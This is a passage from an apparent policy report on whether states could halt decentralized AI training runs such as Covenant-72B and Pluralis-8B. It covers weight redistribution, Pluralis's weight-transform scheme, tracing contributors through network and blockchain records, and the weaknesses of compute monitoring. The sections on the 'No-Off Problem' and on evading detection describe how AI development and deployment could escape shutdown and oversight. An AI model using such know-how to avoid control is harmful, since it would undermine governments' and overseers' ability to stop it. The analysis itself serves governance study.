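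Both moves appear to have been voluntary. After a forced removal, the old maintainers might be unable to direct anyone to the new address, or a court might forbid them to. Winning users' confidence in a replacement would take longer than copying the code.

Pluralis leaves its contributors less choice. Avraham and colleagues explain that its admission server accepts only machines running a current, unmodified version of the company's program. Those machines must also renew their credentials regularly. Contributors may copy and change the public code, but they can't use a modified version in the official run. A court with jurisdiction over the company could therefore make every contributor update or leave.

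This makes whoever ships the updates a better target than the code itself. A state could order that person to stop publishing updates, or to publish one that ends the training run. The second order would do damage well beyond AI training, because people install security fixes when they trust the sender, and government sabotage through updates would give them a reason to stop.

### Weights that every peer already has

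To erase Covenant-72B during training, a state would have had to find the copies held by about 24 active peers, besides Covenant AI's own.

No one could recall the model once it was published. The Apache license that Lidin and colleagues chose lets anyone redistribute the weights and checkpoints, and the company can't revoke it. The models are on Hugging Face. At two bytes per parameter, the 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes, which fit on a cheap portable drive and take about 38 minutes to download over a 500-megabit connection. If Hugging Face deleted the page, anyone who had already downloaded the model could lawfully put it back online.

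People have redistributed the weights of other models, sometimes without permission. In February 2023, Meta began giving its first Llama model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted it as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another. Meta used takedown notices to remove copies from some websites but could not recall the torrent. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM-2 within about a day of releasing it because they had skipped a required safety test, and users put copies back on Hugging Face. In August 2024, the startup Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a mirror on the same site replaced it.

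All three models were popular, but a little-used one might attract no volunteers to keep it available. Removal also deters casual users, who won't search for a torrent, though it does much less to stop a determined user, who needs only one surviving copy.

### A model that no participant can copy

Pluralis wants to prevent this kind of copying. Its founder argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) that people will not pay to train a very large model if anyone can take the result and sell it more cheaply. The paper proposes that contributors instead own shares in a model that runs only on their network.

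Splitting the model into stages does not by itself prevent theft, because a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes changing the stages over time so that those taken at different times are incompatible.

At the boundary between two stages, the earlier stage multiplies its result by a table of weights, $V$, and the later stage begins by multiplying what it receives by another table, $U$. Every so often, the earlier machine generates a random matrix $T$ that has an inverse and shares it with the later one. They then replace their weights as follows:

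$$V \rightarrow VT, \qquad U \rightarrow T^{-1}U$$

The model still works as before, because $(VT)(T^{-1}U) = VU$. Both machines then delete $T$.

Suppose $V$ and $U$ are single numbers, 6 and 0.5, whose product is 3. A transform of 2 changes them to 12 and 0.25, and another of 5 changes them to 60 and 0.05, but their product is still 3. A thief who took the 12 earlier and the 0.05 later gets 0.6, and the stolen copy does not work. The thief could guess the missing factor of 5 in this example, but in a model that passes 2,048 numbers per token between stages, the missing matrix has about two million independent values.

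A thief who saw two consecutive versions would know the transform between them, so newcomers must wait for two changes before they receive a stage. Most language models also add each stage's input to its output. This ties together the transforms at both ends of the stage, so a stolen stage has to match both neighbors.

Long and colleagues estimate the thief's chance of collecting every stage. Let $p$ be the thief's share of all machines, $R$ the number of copies of each stage, $S$ the number of stages and $T$ now the number of time steps. The chance is roughly $(pRT)^S$ without transforms and $(T-2)(3pR)^S$ with them. If there are 100 stages with ten copies each and the thief has 1 percent of the machines, the first estimate reaches certainty after ten steps, while the second is still below one in $10^{47}$ after 40 days of changes every 30 seconds.

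The experiments support the basic idea on a small scale. Ten thousand transforms left the output of two small language models practically unchanged at full precision. The method added 1.6 percent to training time. To simulate theft, the researchers assembled a one-billion-parameter Llama model from mismatched pieces. It initially predicted text about as badly as an untrained model, and retraining it to a fixed standard took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to reach that standard from scratch.

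That takes a lot of computing power, but less than Pluralis promised. The company's *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* claims that obtaining the weights would always take more computing power than training the model. The test may also have made theft unusually hard, because it treated every layer as a separate stage. A model with fewer, larger stages would have fewer mismatched boundaries between stages to repair.

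A thief could also use an easier attack, calculating the missing matrix directly after seeing the same text pass through a boundary at two different times. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent, but they tested the system only in simulations on single machines. The system also depends on most participants being honest, and it does not stop someone from training an imitation on the finished model's answers.

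The 2026 Pluralis-8B run probably didn't test these transforms. Its published configuration doesn't list them, and it used AdamW, a training method that keeps a kind of running average the transforms were not designed for. The company used a simpler protection, keeping the first and last of the model's seven stages to itself. The five middle stages were less secure, because a party with ten of the 60 contributor places, assigned at random, would have had about an even chance of holding all five at once.

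### How such a model could die

Long calls the main danger of this design the "No-Off Problem". A company can switch off its own servers, but a network-owned model keeps running while enough machines stay online, and contributors who earn money from it will be reluctant to leave. Long and colleagues concede that the design could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown and that it prevents outsiders from inspecting the weights. Long also sees a safety benefit, because nobody can take a private copy of the model and remove its safeguards.

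The same design makes the model easier to destroy than one that everybody has copied, because it needs at least one working copy of every stage. Suppose there are seven stages, each held by 16 machines. If half of all the machines disappeared at random, the chance of losing some stage entirely would be about one in 9,400. If 90 percent disappeared, it would be about 76 percent. But someone who knew which machines held a particular stage could destroy the model by removing those 16, a seventh of the total. In the Pluralis-8B run, only eight machines held the first stage.

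Ordinary backups might not be enough to restore the model if its network shut down. An old copy of one stage no longer fits its neighbors after the next few transforms, so restoring the model requires copies of every stage from the same moment. An organization that keeps such a set can restore the model, but it can also sell it, leak it or surrender it to a court. Contributors could each save their own piece at an agreed time, but the model would be lost unless they all returned with their copies.

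### When there is still something to deny

The table shows what a state could still deny people by stopping a run or a network at different times.

| Time | Every peer has the model, as in Covenant-72B | No participant has the whole model, as Pluralis intends |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The whole model | The whole model |
| During training | Only the improvement still to come | The whole model, if every copy of one stage is lost |
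| After training | Very little once the weights are public | The whole model, while it exists only on the network |

In a run like Covenant-72B, the improvement still to come shrinks quickly. DeepMind researchers published a formula in 2022 that predicts a model's error, $L$, from its parameters, $N$, and training tokens, $D$:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For a model with 72 billion parameters, the predicted error is about 8 percent above its final value after a tenth of the 1.1 trillion tokens, and only 2 percent above it halfway through. These figures are rough because Covenant AI used different data, and small differences in error can matter on hard tasks. A checkpoint from the middle of a run also needs some finishing before it performs at its best.

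Finishing the model takes little compute, however. Covenant AI's last two training phases, on higher-quality text and then on example conversations, used about 29 billion tokens, or 2.6 percent of the total. The company did the conversation phase on its own, outside the collective run. At the run's average speed, a single peer could do both phases in about five weeks. If a state broke up the collective halfway through, two dozen parties would therefore still have a model that any of them could finish to a slightly lower standard.

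To deny access to such a model, a state would have to act before training began or within the first week or two. A government could learn of an openly advertised run in time, but the legal case for stopping lawful research is weakest at that stage, because the model does not yet exist and nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

With Pluralis's design, a government could wait to see what the finished model can do before intervening. During the 2026 run, the company's machines saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps, or about every eight hours. At present, a government could therefore order the company to preserve, hand over or delete the complete model, without having to take the network apart.

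## Identifying participants from network and blockchain traces

A government can order Pluralis to hand over a model without knowing who helped train it, but it has to identify the contributors before it can penalize them. Training networks reveal a lot about contributors, because machines need addresses to work together and a paid network needs accounts to send payments to. Linking an address or account to a name takes more work, and proving what that person did takes still more.

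### Address, machine, person and proof

An investigator who has "identified" a participant may have any of four results, and each needs different evidence.

| Result | Usual evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An internet address | A list of peers, or a direct connection to the peer | Somebody else may have put the address on the list |
| A machine | The provider's records for that address at that minute, or a key stored on the machine | Several machines can share an address, and addresses change hands |
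| A legal person | Records of an internet provider, a hosting company or a cryptocurrency exchange | The customer may not be the user |
| Proof of taking part in a run | Signed updates, scores and payments, or the machine itself | A signature points to a key, which people can share or sell |

An investigator might trace a peer's IP address to a hosting company whose records show which machine had the address on the day in question and which customer was renting it. If the customer is a university laboratory whose nine members all know the password, the investigator has identified a machine and a legal person but still doesn't know who ran the training software.

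In 2018, a US federal appeals court dismissed a film company's claim against a man whose internet connection someone had used to share a film. The connection served an adult care home, where residents and visitors could use it. The court held that being the registered subscriber was not enough on its own to support the claim.

Each peer in a training network normally has a cryptographic key that it uses to sign its messages. If the same key or a linked one receives payments, an investigator can trace it to an exchange and from there to a customer, without learning an internet address. The signatures are also better evidence of participation than an address, because only someone with the key could have made them.

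The fine needed to deter a volunteer depends on how often investigators can trace contributors and prove their involvement. In the earlier example, a volunteer with \$20 to gain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the fine would be deterred only if it exceeded \$20,000. If investigators could do this for three in ten contributors, a fine of about \$67 would be enough.

Anyone can collect the addresses in an open network, but turning them into names usually requires a court's help. Internet providers, hosting companies and exchanges generally disclose customers' names in response to a legal demand, which needs a basis such as a suspected crime, a tax inquiry or a civil claim. Pooling computers to train a model provides none of these, so a government would have trouble identifying participants unless a law forbade the training run or the government suspected them of something else.

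### What each network reveals

The main networks' documentation shows how much information a peer reveals simply by taking part. The last column of the table lists records that a company has or could easily have.

| Network | Open to anyone | Open to other peers | In a company's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hivemind | Whatever the organizers publish | Internet address, port and peer ID | Nothing by default |
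| Psyche | Participants' keys, on Solana | Internet addresses on direct connections | Approved contributors, and relayed connections |
| Gensyn's RL Swarm | Wallet, peer ID and logged contributions | The address a peer connects from | Email address or other login |
| Bittensor | Both wallet keys, stake, and any published address | Uploaded updates | Storage and exchange accounts |
| Pluralis-8B | Hugging Face username and score | Internet address, port and peer ID | Hugging Face and hosting accounts |

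Hivemind's design makes its members easy to see, even though it has no central list of them. Learning@home's *Hivemind DHT* explains that machines find one another at addresses that combine a public internet address, a port number and a peer ID. Any member can read what the others have stored in the shared lookup table. The software's manual, Learning@home (2020), lists a module for crawling the table, or going through it systematically to find its members.

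Entries in the table expire, after ten minutes in the manual's example, so an investigator has to record them during the run. A machine behind a strict firewall can also connect to peers without announcing its own address. A crawl would miss it, but those peers would still see where the connection came from.

Psyche separates names from addresses more carefully. According to Nous Research, its peers identify one another by public keys, which stay the same when a machine moves to another network. But about nine in ten connections are direct, and these show each side the other's internet address. iroh's *Distributed AI Training at Global Scale*, a case study by the makers of Psyche's networking software, reports 30 to 50 machines in a run. In a run of 40, a peer that tried to reach all 39 others would therefore learn roughly 35 addresses.

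The remaining connections pass through five relays that n0, the company behind iroh, hosts for Nous Research. A relay can't decrypt the messages, but it needs information about which connections to join. The software's lookup records can also contain a machine's internet addresses, according to iroh, though Nous Research may have set up Psyche differently. Either way, a court with jurisdiction over n0 could ask the company about connections that an ordinary member can't see. The court could also ask Nous Research, which approved the contributors.

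Gensyn asks users for an email address or a login such as a Google account, and its *RL Swarm* describes how this login is linked to their machines. The company Alchemy creates a blockchain account for the user and stores its private key. The user's machine generates a separate key for its peer ID, and the account registers that ID on the blockchain. If someone signs up several machines with one email address, all their peer IDs lead to the same account. The public can see the account and the IDs, and the login service can connect them to the email address.

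Blockchain records remain after a training run ends. Gensyn's *RL Swarm (Paused)* reports that no official swarms are running, but the chain logged earlier contributions under the participants' identities. Gensyn's *Infrastructure* presents lasting identity as an advantage because it lets people and programs build a reputation. It would also let an investigator see a year later which accounts took part, whereas expired Hivemind entries are gone. A government can use old records to punish participants, but it needs current addresses to interrupt a run.

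Bittensor can publicly link a miner's internet address to a wallet. The wallet has a hotkey, which signs everyday operations, and a coldkey, which controls the money. To receive connections from validators, the miner writes a public internet address and port to the chain and signs the entry with the hotkey, according to Bittensor's *serve-axon*. *Neuron Discovery*, part of the bittensor-rs programming library for the chain, retrieves each participant's hotkey, coldkey, stake and address together. A miner can later stop advertising the address, but the old entry remains in the chain's history.

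Publishing a network address is optional, and the Covenant-72B peers had little need to because they exchanged updates through storage buckets. But the web address of a Cloudflare bucket contains the customer's account ID, which Cloudflare can use to find the account and any billing details it has.

Pluralis requires each contributor to supply a Hugging Face token, which the admission server uses only to establish identity, according to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*. Each contributor's machine also generates a key, and Pluralis warns that the server will reject that key if it later appears under another Hugging Face account. Contributors can look themselves up by username on a public dashboard. A username may be a pseudonym, but Hugging Face has a verified email address for the account.

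Many "volunteer" machines are rented, so the rental marketplace also has a record of who rented them. Pluralis' *Agora Client* shows beginners how to rent a graphics card on the marketplace Vast.ai, which requires a confirmed email address and a payment method. The run rejected machines that needed 80 milliseconds or more to exchange a message with its North American peers, so nearly all the machines must have been in or near North America. The people renting them could have been anywhere, so an American court could have had jurisdiction over most of the hardware but not over some of the contributors.

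### What counts as taking part

A machine can appear on a list of peers before it has contributed anything to the model. In the Pluralis run, a new machine spent its first 400 training steps copying the group's averaged weights. It received no text and contributed nothing to the model during those steps, but it already earned points for being present. Over the next 100 steps it processed real text and earned points for computing, but the other peers still left its weights out of their average. It contributed fully only after that.

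At the run's average speed, the first phase lasted more than six hours, so someone who joined out of curiosity and left after an afternoon would appear in the run's records without having trained anything. The two kinds of points would distinguish that person from someone who did train, so the company's own records are much better evidence of participation than an outsider's list of addresses.

A paid run leaves more records. Covenant AI's validator scored the updates, and Bittensor's chain recorded what each hotkey earned. Together, these records can show that a particular key delivered useful work in a particular week, but not who was using it or whether it had changed hands. An investigator would still want the machine, a message in which its owner discusses the run, or a witness.

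### Following the money

A public blockchain records every payment between addresses but not the names of their owners. To identify an owner, investigators group addresses that seem to have the same owner, then look for a business that knows who owns one of them. Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues demonstrated this in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013). They made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other services, which showed them some of the addresses those businesses used. When a Bitcoin payment drew on several addresses, they inferred that one party controlled them all, because the payment needed a signature for each.

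That inference doesn't carry over to Bittensor or Ethereum, where an ordinary transfer comes from a single account. Friedhelm Victor's *Address Clustering Heuristics for Ethereum* (2020) relies mainly on exchange deposit addresses instead. An exchange typically gives each customer a personal deposit address, so two accounts that pay into the same one probably belong to the same customer. Using this rule and two others on four years of data, Victor grouped 17.9 percent of active user accounts and found more than 340,000 parties that probably controlled several accounts each.

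The method would suit a token-paid training run because miners who want to pay for electricity in dollars usually have to sell their tokens, and the large exchanges check their customers' identity documents. If six coldkeys from the Covenant-72B run sent tokens to one exchange deposit address, the exchange could identify the customer, and the six apparent contributors would probably be one. Even miners who never sell need some TAO to register on a subnet, and the chain records which account sent it to them.

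Exchanges do hand over records that identify their customers. In 2017, a federal court ordered the American exchange Coinbase to give the Internal Revenue Service the names, addresses and transactions of customers who had bought, sold, sent or received at least \$20,000 in a year. Coinbase told about 13,000 customers that it would comply. The agency had first asked for three years of records on every American customer, but narrowed its request after Coinbase resisted. The agency was enforcing tax law, so the case does not show that a government could obtain the names of people whose only known activity was training a model.

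iroh describes Psyche's blockchain as useful for paying people whose identity is unknown. It is unknown to the payer, but once recipients cash out at an exchange, a court can find out what the payer can't. Unpaid volunteers, such as the contributors to Pluralis-8B, leave no such trail, so an investigator would have to rely on their accounts and internet addresses.

An exchange's records show who received the payment, but the recipient may be an investor who financed the hardware, a friend with a verified account, or a business that runs miners for its customers. The records may be conclusive evidence that someone profited from a run, but they are weaker evidence that the same person operated a peer.

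### What monitors of similar networks found

People have collected internet addresses from BitTorrent, the file-sharing system, for longer than from any other open network. In *Spying the World from Your Laptop*, Stevens Le Blond and colleagues (2010) used one machine to collect 148 million addresses in 103 days, so collection on this scale evidently doesn't require a government's resources. They also found the address of the original uploader for 70 percent of the files they followed.

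The addresses did not reliably show who had shared files. In 2007 and 2008, Michael Piatek, Tadayoshi Kohno and Arvind Krishnamurthy of the University of Washington studied how copyright owners found people to accuse. Their software requested lists of participants from BitTorrent's trackers, the servers that list who is sharing a file, but never uploaded or downloaded any of the files. The university still received more than 400 copyright complaints about the researchers' machines, because the companies monitoring BitTorrent had accused addresses only because they were on a list.

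The researchers then deliberately implicated devices that were not sharing files. Some trackers let a participant report an internet address other than its own, so the team reported the addresses of university equipment. Three printers drew nine complaints. A monitoring company that had tried to download part of a file from each address would have found that the printers had nothing to share.

Bittensor's published addresses need the same check. The miner supplies the address, and publishing it doesn't start a server there. The documented procedure doesn't test whether the miner controls the address, so a malicious miner could probably publish a stranger's. The signature proves which key made the entry, but an investigator would have to connect to the address and get a reply signed with that key before treating the machine as a miner's. Pluralis-8B's normal operation provided a better check,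 because other machines sent work to each active peer and received results from it.

The storage network IPFS is technically closer to Hivemind, which uses the same address format. In *Mapping the Interplanetary Filesystem*, Sebastian Henningsen and colleagues (2020) crawled the network repeatedly by requesting a list of peers from each machine they found. They counted an average of 44,474 machines at any one time. At least 52 percent were behind home routers or similar equipment and did not accept outside connections, so the crawler could list them but not examine them.

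Later crawls produced very different estimates of how much of the network was in the cloud. Dennis Trautwein and colleagues (2022) found that under 2.3 percent of addresses belonged to cloud companies, whereas Leonhard Balduf and colleagues (2023) put almost 80 percent of the network's core machines in the cloud. Much of the gap comes from how they counted. If ten home machines get a new address every day and ten rented servers keep theirs, a list of every address seen over 40 days contains 400 home addresses and ten cloud addresses, which makes the cloud share appear to be 2.4 percent. A snapshot on any single day would show 50 percent.

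The same mistake could badly distort an estimate of how many people belong to a training collective. It could also lead a government to ask the wrong companies for records. If most peers rent their machines, a few hosting companies could identify most of the customers. If most run their machines at home, the government would have to ask many internet providers, which keep records of changing addresses for only a limited time.

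An observer can sometimes link public keys to network addresses even when a system's designers tried to prevent this, as on Ethereum. Ethereum validators vote on new blocks under public keys, and machines relay these votes to one another, so receiving a vote from a machine doesn't normally reveal where the vote originated. In *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, Lioba Heimbach and colleagues (2024) found a way to infer the origin. Ethereum divides the votes among 64 channels, and a typical machine forwards other validators' votes on only two of them. If a machine keeps delivering one validator's votes on channels it doesn't normally forward, that validator is probably running on it.

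The team used four listening machines and three days of data to locate more than 15 percent of Ethereum's validators, and needed no court order or cooperation from anyone. That is far from a complete register, but Ethereum had hundreds of thousands of validators. The Ethereum Foundation paid the team a reward for reporting the weakness.

A training collective is a much smaller target. One observer could contact every peer in a run of 40, and on several networks the software pairs keys with addresses, so the observer would not need to infer the matches statistically. It is unclear whether anyone has done a comparable crawl of an AI training network. Without such a crawl, the documentation shows what an observer could collect, but not how complete or accurate the resulting list would be.

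### Why watching from outside is harder

All these observers joined the network or read its public records. A government might instead try to recognize training by watching internet lines, without knowing which collective it was looking for. This is much harder because very few lines connect to a training machine.

Suppose there are 200 training sites among 10 million lines. A detector recognizes 99 percent of the sites and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of the other lines. It will find 198 sites, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent lines. The share of alarms that are correct is

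$$\frac{0.99 \times 200}{0.99 \times 200 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}800} \approx 1.9\%$$

Investigators would have to look into about 50 lines for each site they found. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 50,000 for even half the alarms to be correct. Repeating the test might not help, because a video studio that sends large files every night would probably trigger the same false alarm every time.

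Published detectors are much less accurate than this. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but they used measurements from inside cooperative data centers, such as chip and memory use, that can't be seen from an internet line. If 95 percent accuracy meant a 95 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate, the same search would find 190 sites and wrongly flag half a million other lines. Ansari adds that accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers and that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people trying to fool them.

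Electricity use is just as hard to interpret. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts, which stands out on a building's meter. A collective spreads the load across many buildings. A peer with eight B200 chips draws roughly 14 kilowatts, and a home computer with one gaming card draws less than an electric heater. Even at large sites, an observer can't tell AI training from climate simulation by power use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

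The same detector is more useful when investigators start with a list of addresses. If a crawl produced 60 addresses, of which 54 belonged to real peers, the detector would confirm about 53 of those 54 and almost certainly clear the other six. Traffic analysis can therefore help check what an observer inside the network has found, even though it is a poor way to discover a collective.

Cloud companies can see more than anyone monitoring network traffic. For billing alone, they record which chips a customer used and for how long, along with network and power use. Ansari rates these records as usable now and stricter identity checks on customers as feasible in the near term. But each company sees only its own customers. Kryś and colleagues list data volume and the addresses a group of machines contacts as possible signs of split-up training, but expect detection to be difficult unless cloud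 providers share information. Such sharing would also mean collecting data on many customers who are doing nothing unusual.

### Countermeasures designed for a hidden developer

Some proposed treaties would ban large training runs and require owners to register their computing clusters. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) examined how such rules would fare against a well-funded developer determined to break them. He concluded that distributed training could let such a developer exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without using any site large enough to require registration. He then rated the measures a government might take in response.

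| Measure | Against non-state developers | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration of clusters with large memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
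| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The ratings are Rahman's judgment of how well each measure would work if a government adopted it, not results from trials. He rates traffic monitoring low, which is consistent with the base-rate problem, but he gives a different reason. Most traffic is encrypted, so only its volume and destination can be analyzed, and low-communication training doesn't produce enough traffic to stand out.

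Whistleblower programs rate well because a secret operation with hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair its machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman's model is the American securities regulator's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would apply the idea to illegal chip exports. An open collective advertises for members, so it has no such secret to expose. An informant could still help connect a username to a real person, but most contributors have never met one another. The rewards would also be small, at \$50 to \$150 on a \$500 fine.

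With a chip registry, investigators could skip the first two steps because they would start with the owner's name. A registry with location checks would measure how quickly a chip answers a signal from a known place. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of that place. Rahman acknowledges that existing chips can't do this unless they already have suitable firmware, so older hardware would stay outside the system for years.

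Such a registry would probably cover the data-center chips behind Covenant-72B, but not the gaming cards that made up most of Pluralis-8B. It would show who owned a chip and roughly where it was, but not what it was computing. A university with eight registered chips might be using them to train a language model with strangers or to study proteins. To tell which, a government would need the collective's own records or an inspection.

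Rahman argues for short-notice inspections partly by citing those that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites. The two governments had agreed to these inspections by treaty, and the inspections stopped in 2020, first because of the pandemic and later because relations broke down. Someone contributing a graphics card from home has not agreed to be inspected. Police would generally need a warrant to enter, and a judge would want to know which crime they expected to find evidence of.

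## What punishing identified companies and contributors could achieve

If a legislature banned some kind of training run and investigators could identify who was behind one, the threat of punishment would frighten some participants far more than others. A company with investors has more to lose than a student with a graphics card, but it can also drop one project and continue the rest of its business.

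| Who | What they could lose | What might keep them going |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporated developers | Customers, funding, the company itself | Very little, if the run is a side project |
| Core engineers | Liberty, savings, a career | Belief in open AI, or a home in a country that won't extradite them |
| Professional compute providers | Hardware, other customers, access to new chips | Better pay than other customers offer |
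| Hobbyists | A fine or a graphics card | Conviction |
| Anonymous participants | Nothing until somebody identifies them | Tokens or conviction |

### Companies with more to lose than a training run

Nous Research, which built Psyche, is a Delaware corporation, according to its *Terms of Service*. The crypto investment firm Paradigm supplied most of the \$50 million Nous raised in 2025, according to the wiki PrivacyTools. Bipsiq's *Nous Research Raises \$90 Million Series B at \$1.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) names Robot Ventures as the lead investor in the company's next round, that October. The new money is for selling a software agent called Hermes to businesses, according to Dina's *Nous Research raises \$90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (2026).

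Prime Intellect is based in San Francisco. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports that Radical Ventures led a \$130 million investment in the company, which had over 6,000 customers and more than \$100 million in annualized revenue. According to *Head of Legal*, a job advertisement on ZipRecruiter, the company negotiates computing contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Its investors could add to the pressure. Nvidia, for example, needs American export licenses to sell its best chips in some countries and would not want a company it has invested in to be in a dispute with the government that issues them.

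The other developers have raised less. Kryś and colleagues put Pluralis's funding at \$7.6 million in mid-2025. It is also less clear where Pluralis, Gensyn and Covenant AI are incorporated, which matters because a court can most easily enforce an order against a company in its home jurisdiction.

For Nous Research, a 1 percent chance of losing a business worth \$1.5 billion is an expected loss of \$15 million. Renting all the chips in the Covenant-72B run for its full length would have cost about \$1.5 million at \$4 per chip-hour. A sensible board would not take that risk for a run of that size, so a credible legal threat would probably make either American company give up collective training at once. Their quitting might not change much, because both companies now make their money, or hope to, from other products.

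The record industry's experience suggests that punishing companies can fail to suppress a technology even when every case succeeds. In *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities*, Giblin (2012) recounts how copyright owners won every major American case against makers of file-sharing software, starting with Napster. Yet by 2007 there were more such programs than ever. One large code-hosting site listed 2,180 file-sharing projects in October 2007 and 3,502 about 14 months later. Giblin explains that the law was based on the assumption that only a few firms could make such products, when almost any programmer could write one.

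That assumption holds much better for large training runs. A student wrote Napster in a few months, but only a handful of teams have trained a large model over the internet, and they needed expensive chips to do it. Punishing those teams would therefore hinder decentralized training more than closing Napster hindered file sharing. Punishment would achieve less as the software improved and more people learned to use it.

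Threatening core engineers would have a similar effect, since they have experience that a successor would lack. They are also easy to find. The Covenant-72B report lists nine authors, two of them at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Most people with their skills could get a well-paid job elsewhere, so they would give up little by leaving a collective.

### What it takes to deter a contributor

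A contributor has reason to leave when the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from staying. Take a paid peer that rents eight B200 chips at an assumed \$4 per chip-hour. In a 30-day month it pays

$$8 \times \$4 \times 720 = \$23{,}040$$

If the tokens it earns are worth 20 percent more than that, its profit is \$4,608. A \$50,000 penalty outweighs the profit once the monthly chance of paying it passes

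$$p = \frac{4{,}608}{50{,}000} \approx 9.2\%$$

The margin is also an assumption, and doubling it would double the required chance. The table repeats the calculation for three other contributors, using invented but plausible figures and a smaller penalty for the volunteers.

| Contributor | Monthly gain from staying | Penalty | Monthly chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer renting eight B200s | \$4,608 | \$50,000 | 9.2% |
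| Chip owner with another customer waiting | \$1,000 | \$50,000 | 2% |
| Casual volunteer | \$20 | \$3,000 | 0.7% |
| Committed hobbyist | \$170 | \$3,000 | 5.7% |

The chip owner is easier to deter than the renter because the owner's machines would earn money without the collective. An owner who leaves loses only the difference between what the collective pays and what the next customer would pay.

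The committed hobbyist spends \$30 a month on electricity and values the experience at \$200. That value could rise if the government starts prosecuting people for taking part, because someone who regards open AI as a cause may then care more about contributing. If it rose to \$500, the chance of punishment needed to deter the hobbyist would increase from 5.7 to almost 16 percent.

These are high probabilities for most offenses, but a collective has few peers to penalize. With about 24 active peers, as in the Covenant-72B run, a 9.2 percent monthly chance means penalizing two or three a month. One team of prosecutors could manage that if it could identify the peers and they lived where it could prosecute them.

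### The lawsuits against file sharers

The best-documented attempt to scare ordinary people away from a peer-to-peer network began on June 25, 2003, when the RIAA, the record companies' trade group, warned that it would sue thousands of people who shared music online. It filed the first 261 lawsuits on September 8. One defendant was a 12-year-old girl in public housing in New York, whose case ended with a \$2,000 payment and a public apology. By October 2007 the industry had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, according to EFF (2008), which opposed the campaign. Most who settled paid between \$3,000 and \$11,000.

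The actual risk to any one file sharer was tiny. Thirty thousand cases in 49 months is about 610 a month, and more than 20 million Americans were using file-sharing software in early 2004, so the monthly chance was about one in 33,000. At the usual settlements, the expected cost per person was between 9 and 34 cents a month.

Even so, many people told interviewers that they had stopped. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (2004) reported that the share of American internet users who downloaded music had fallen by half since the suits began. A fifth of those who still downloaded or shared files said the suits had made them do so less often.

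Some of the earlier figures are weaker evidence than they seemed. CNN/Money's *Music sharing slows* (2003) credited the industry's legal threats with reducing the number of households acquiring music files from 14.5 million in April 2003 to 10.4 million in June. Almost all of that decline came before the industry's June 25 warning, although the industry had sued four students in April. Naraine's *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* (2003) reported a 15 percent drop in visitors to the file-sharing network Kazaa by the week ending July 6, which included a national holiday.

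Another weakness of surveys is that people may not admit to something that could get them sued. Four economists and business researchers avoided this problem by tracking what 2,056 active Kazaa users did in 2003 and 2004. *Bhattacharjee, Gopal, Lertwachara and Marsden (2006b)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence's catalog of copyright research, reports that sharing fell at first and that people who shared many files reacted differently from those who shared few, but that a wide selection of music remained available throughout.

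The effect then faded. *Lesson Spurned?* (Bachmann, 2007) compared three Pew surveys and found that the share of internet users who downloaded music fell from 29 percent in spring 2003 to 14.5 percent late that year, then rose to 22 percent by early 2005. Some of the recovery came from legal online music stores, which had become popular in the meantime. By 2005 they served 10 percent of internet users, compared with 12 percent for peer-to-peer networks. But a monitoring company cited by EFF also measured growth on the peer-to-peer networks themselves, which averaged 8.9 million simultaneous users in June 2005, up 20 percent in a year.

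The suits had their weakest effect on experienced users. Bachmann found that among people who had been online for at least seven years, the share who made files available to others rose from 20 to 27 percent during 2003. Among the newest users, it fell from 17 to 12 percent. The question covered photographs and games as well as music, so it is only a rough measure of music sharing. People who join training runs resemble the experienced users more than the new ones.

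Fear explains only part of the decline. Of the people who had given up downloading, 26 percent said they were afraid of getting into trouble, 15 percent blamed viruses and other computer problems, and 13 percent said it was too slow. Only 142 people answered that question, so the percentages are imprecise.

IP-Watch's *Both sides claim victory in US music industry file sharing litigation* (2008) reports that, five years after the first suits, the industry called them a strong deterrent. EFF's lawyer Fred von Lohmann accepted that the suits had deterred some people but said there was insufficient evidence that they were a strong deterrent. The evidence fits a large early effect on casual users, who probably overestimated their risk and then lost their fear as months passed and nobody they knew received a letter.

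The industry also offered an amnesty, under which the RIAA would not sue users who promised to stop and delete their music. It failed because the RIAA did not own the copyrights, so the record companies and songwriters could still have sued anyone who confessed. Only 1,108 people signed before the RIAA ended the program in April 2004.

### How a training run differs from a shared song

A song stays available as long as one person shares it, so thousands of Kazaa users could leave without making popular music hard to find. A training run, however, needs many peers at the same time to make progress. If half of them leave, the run takes roughly twice as long. Partial deterrence, which did little to the supply of music, could therefore slow a training run substantially.

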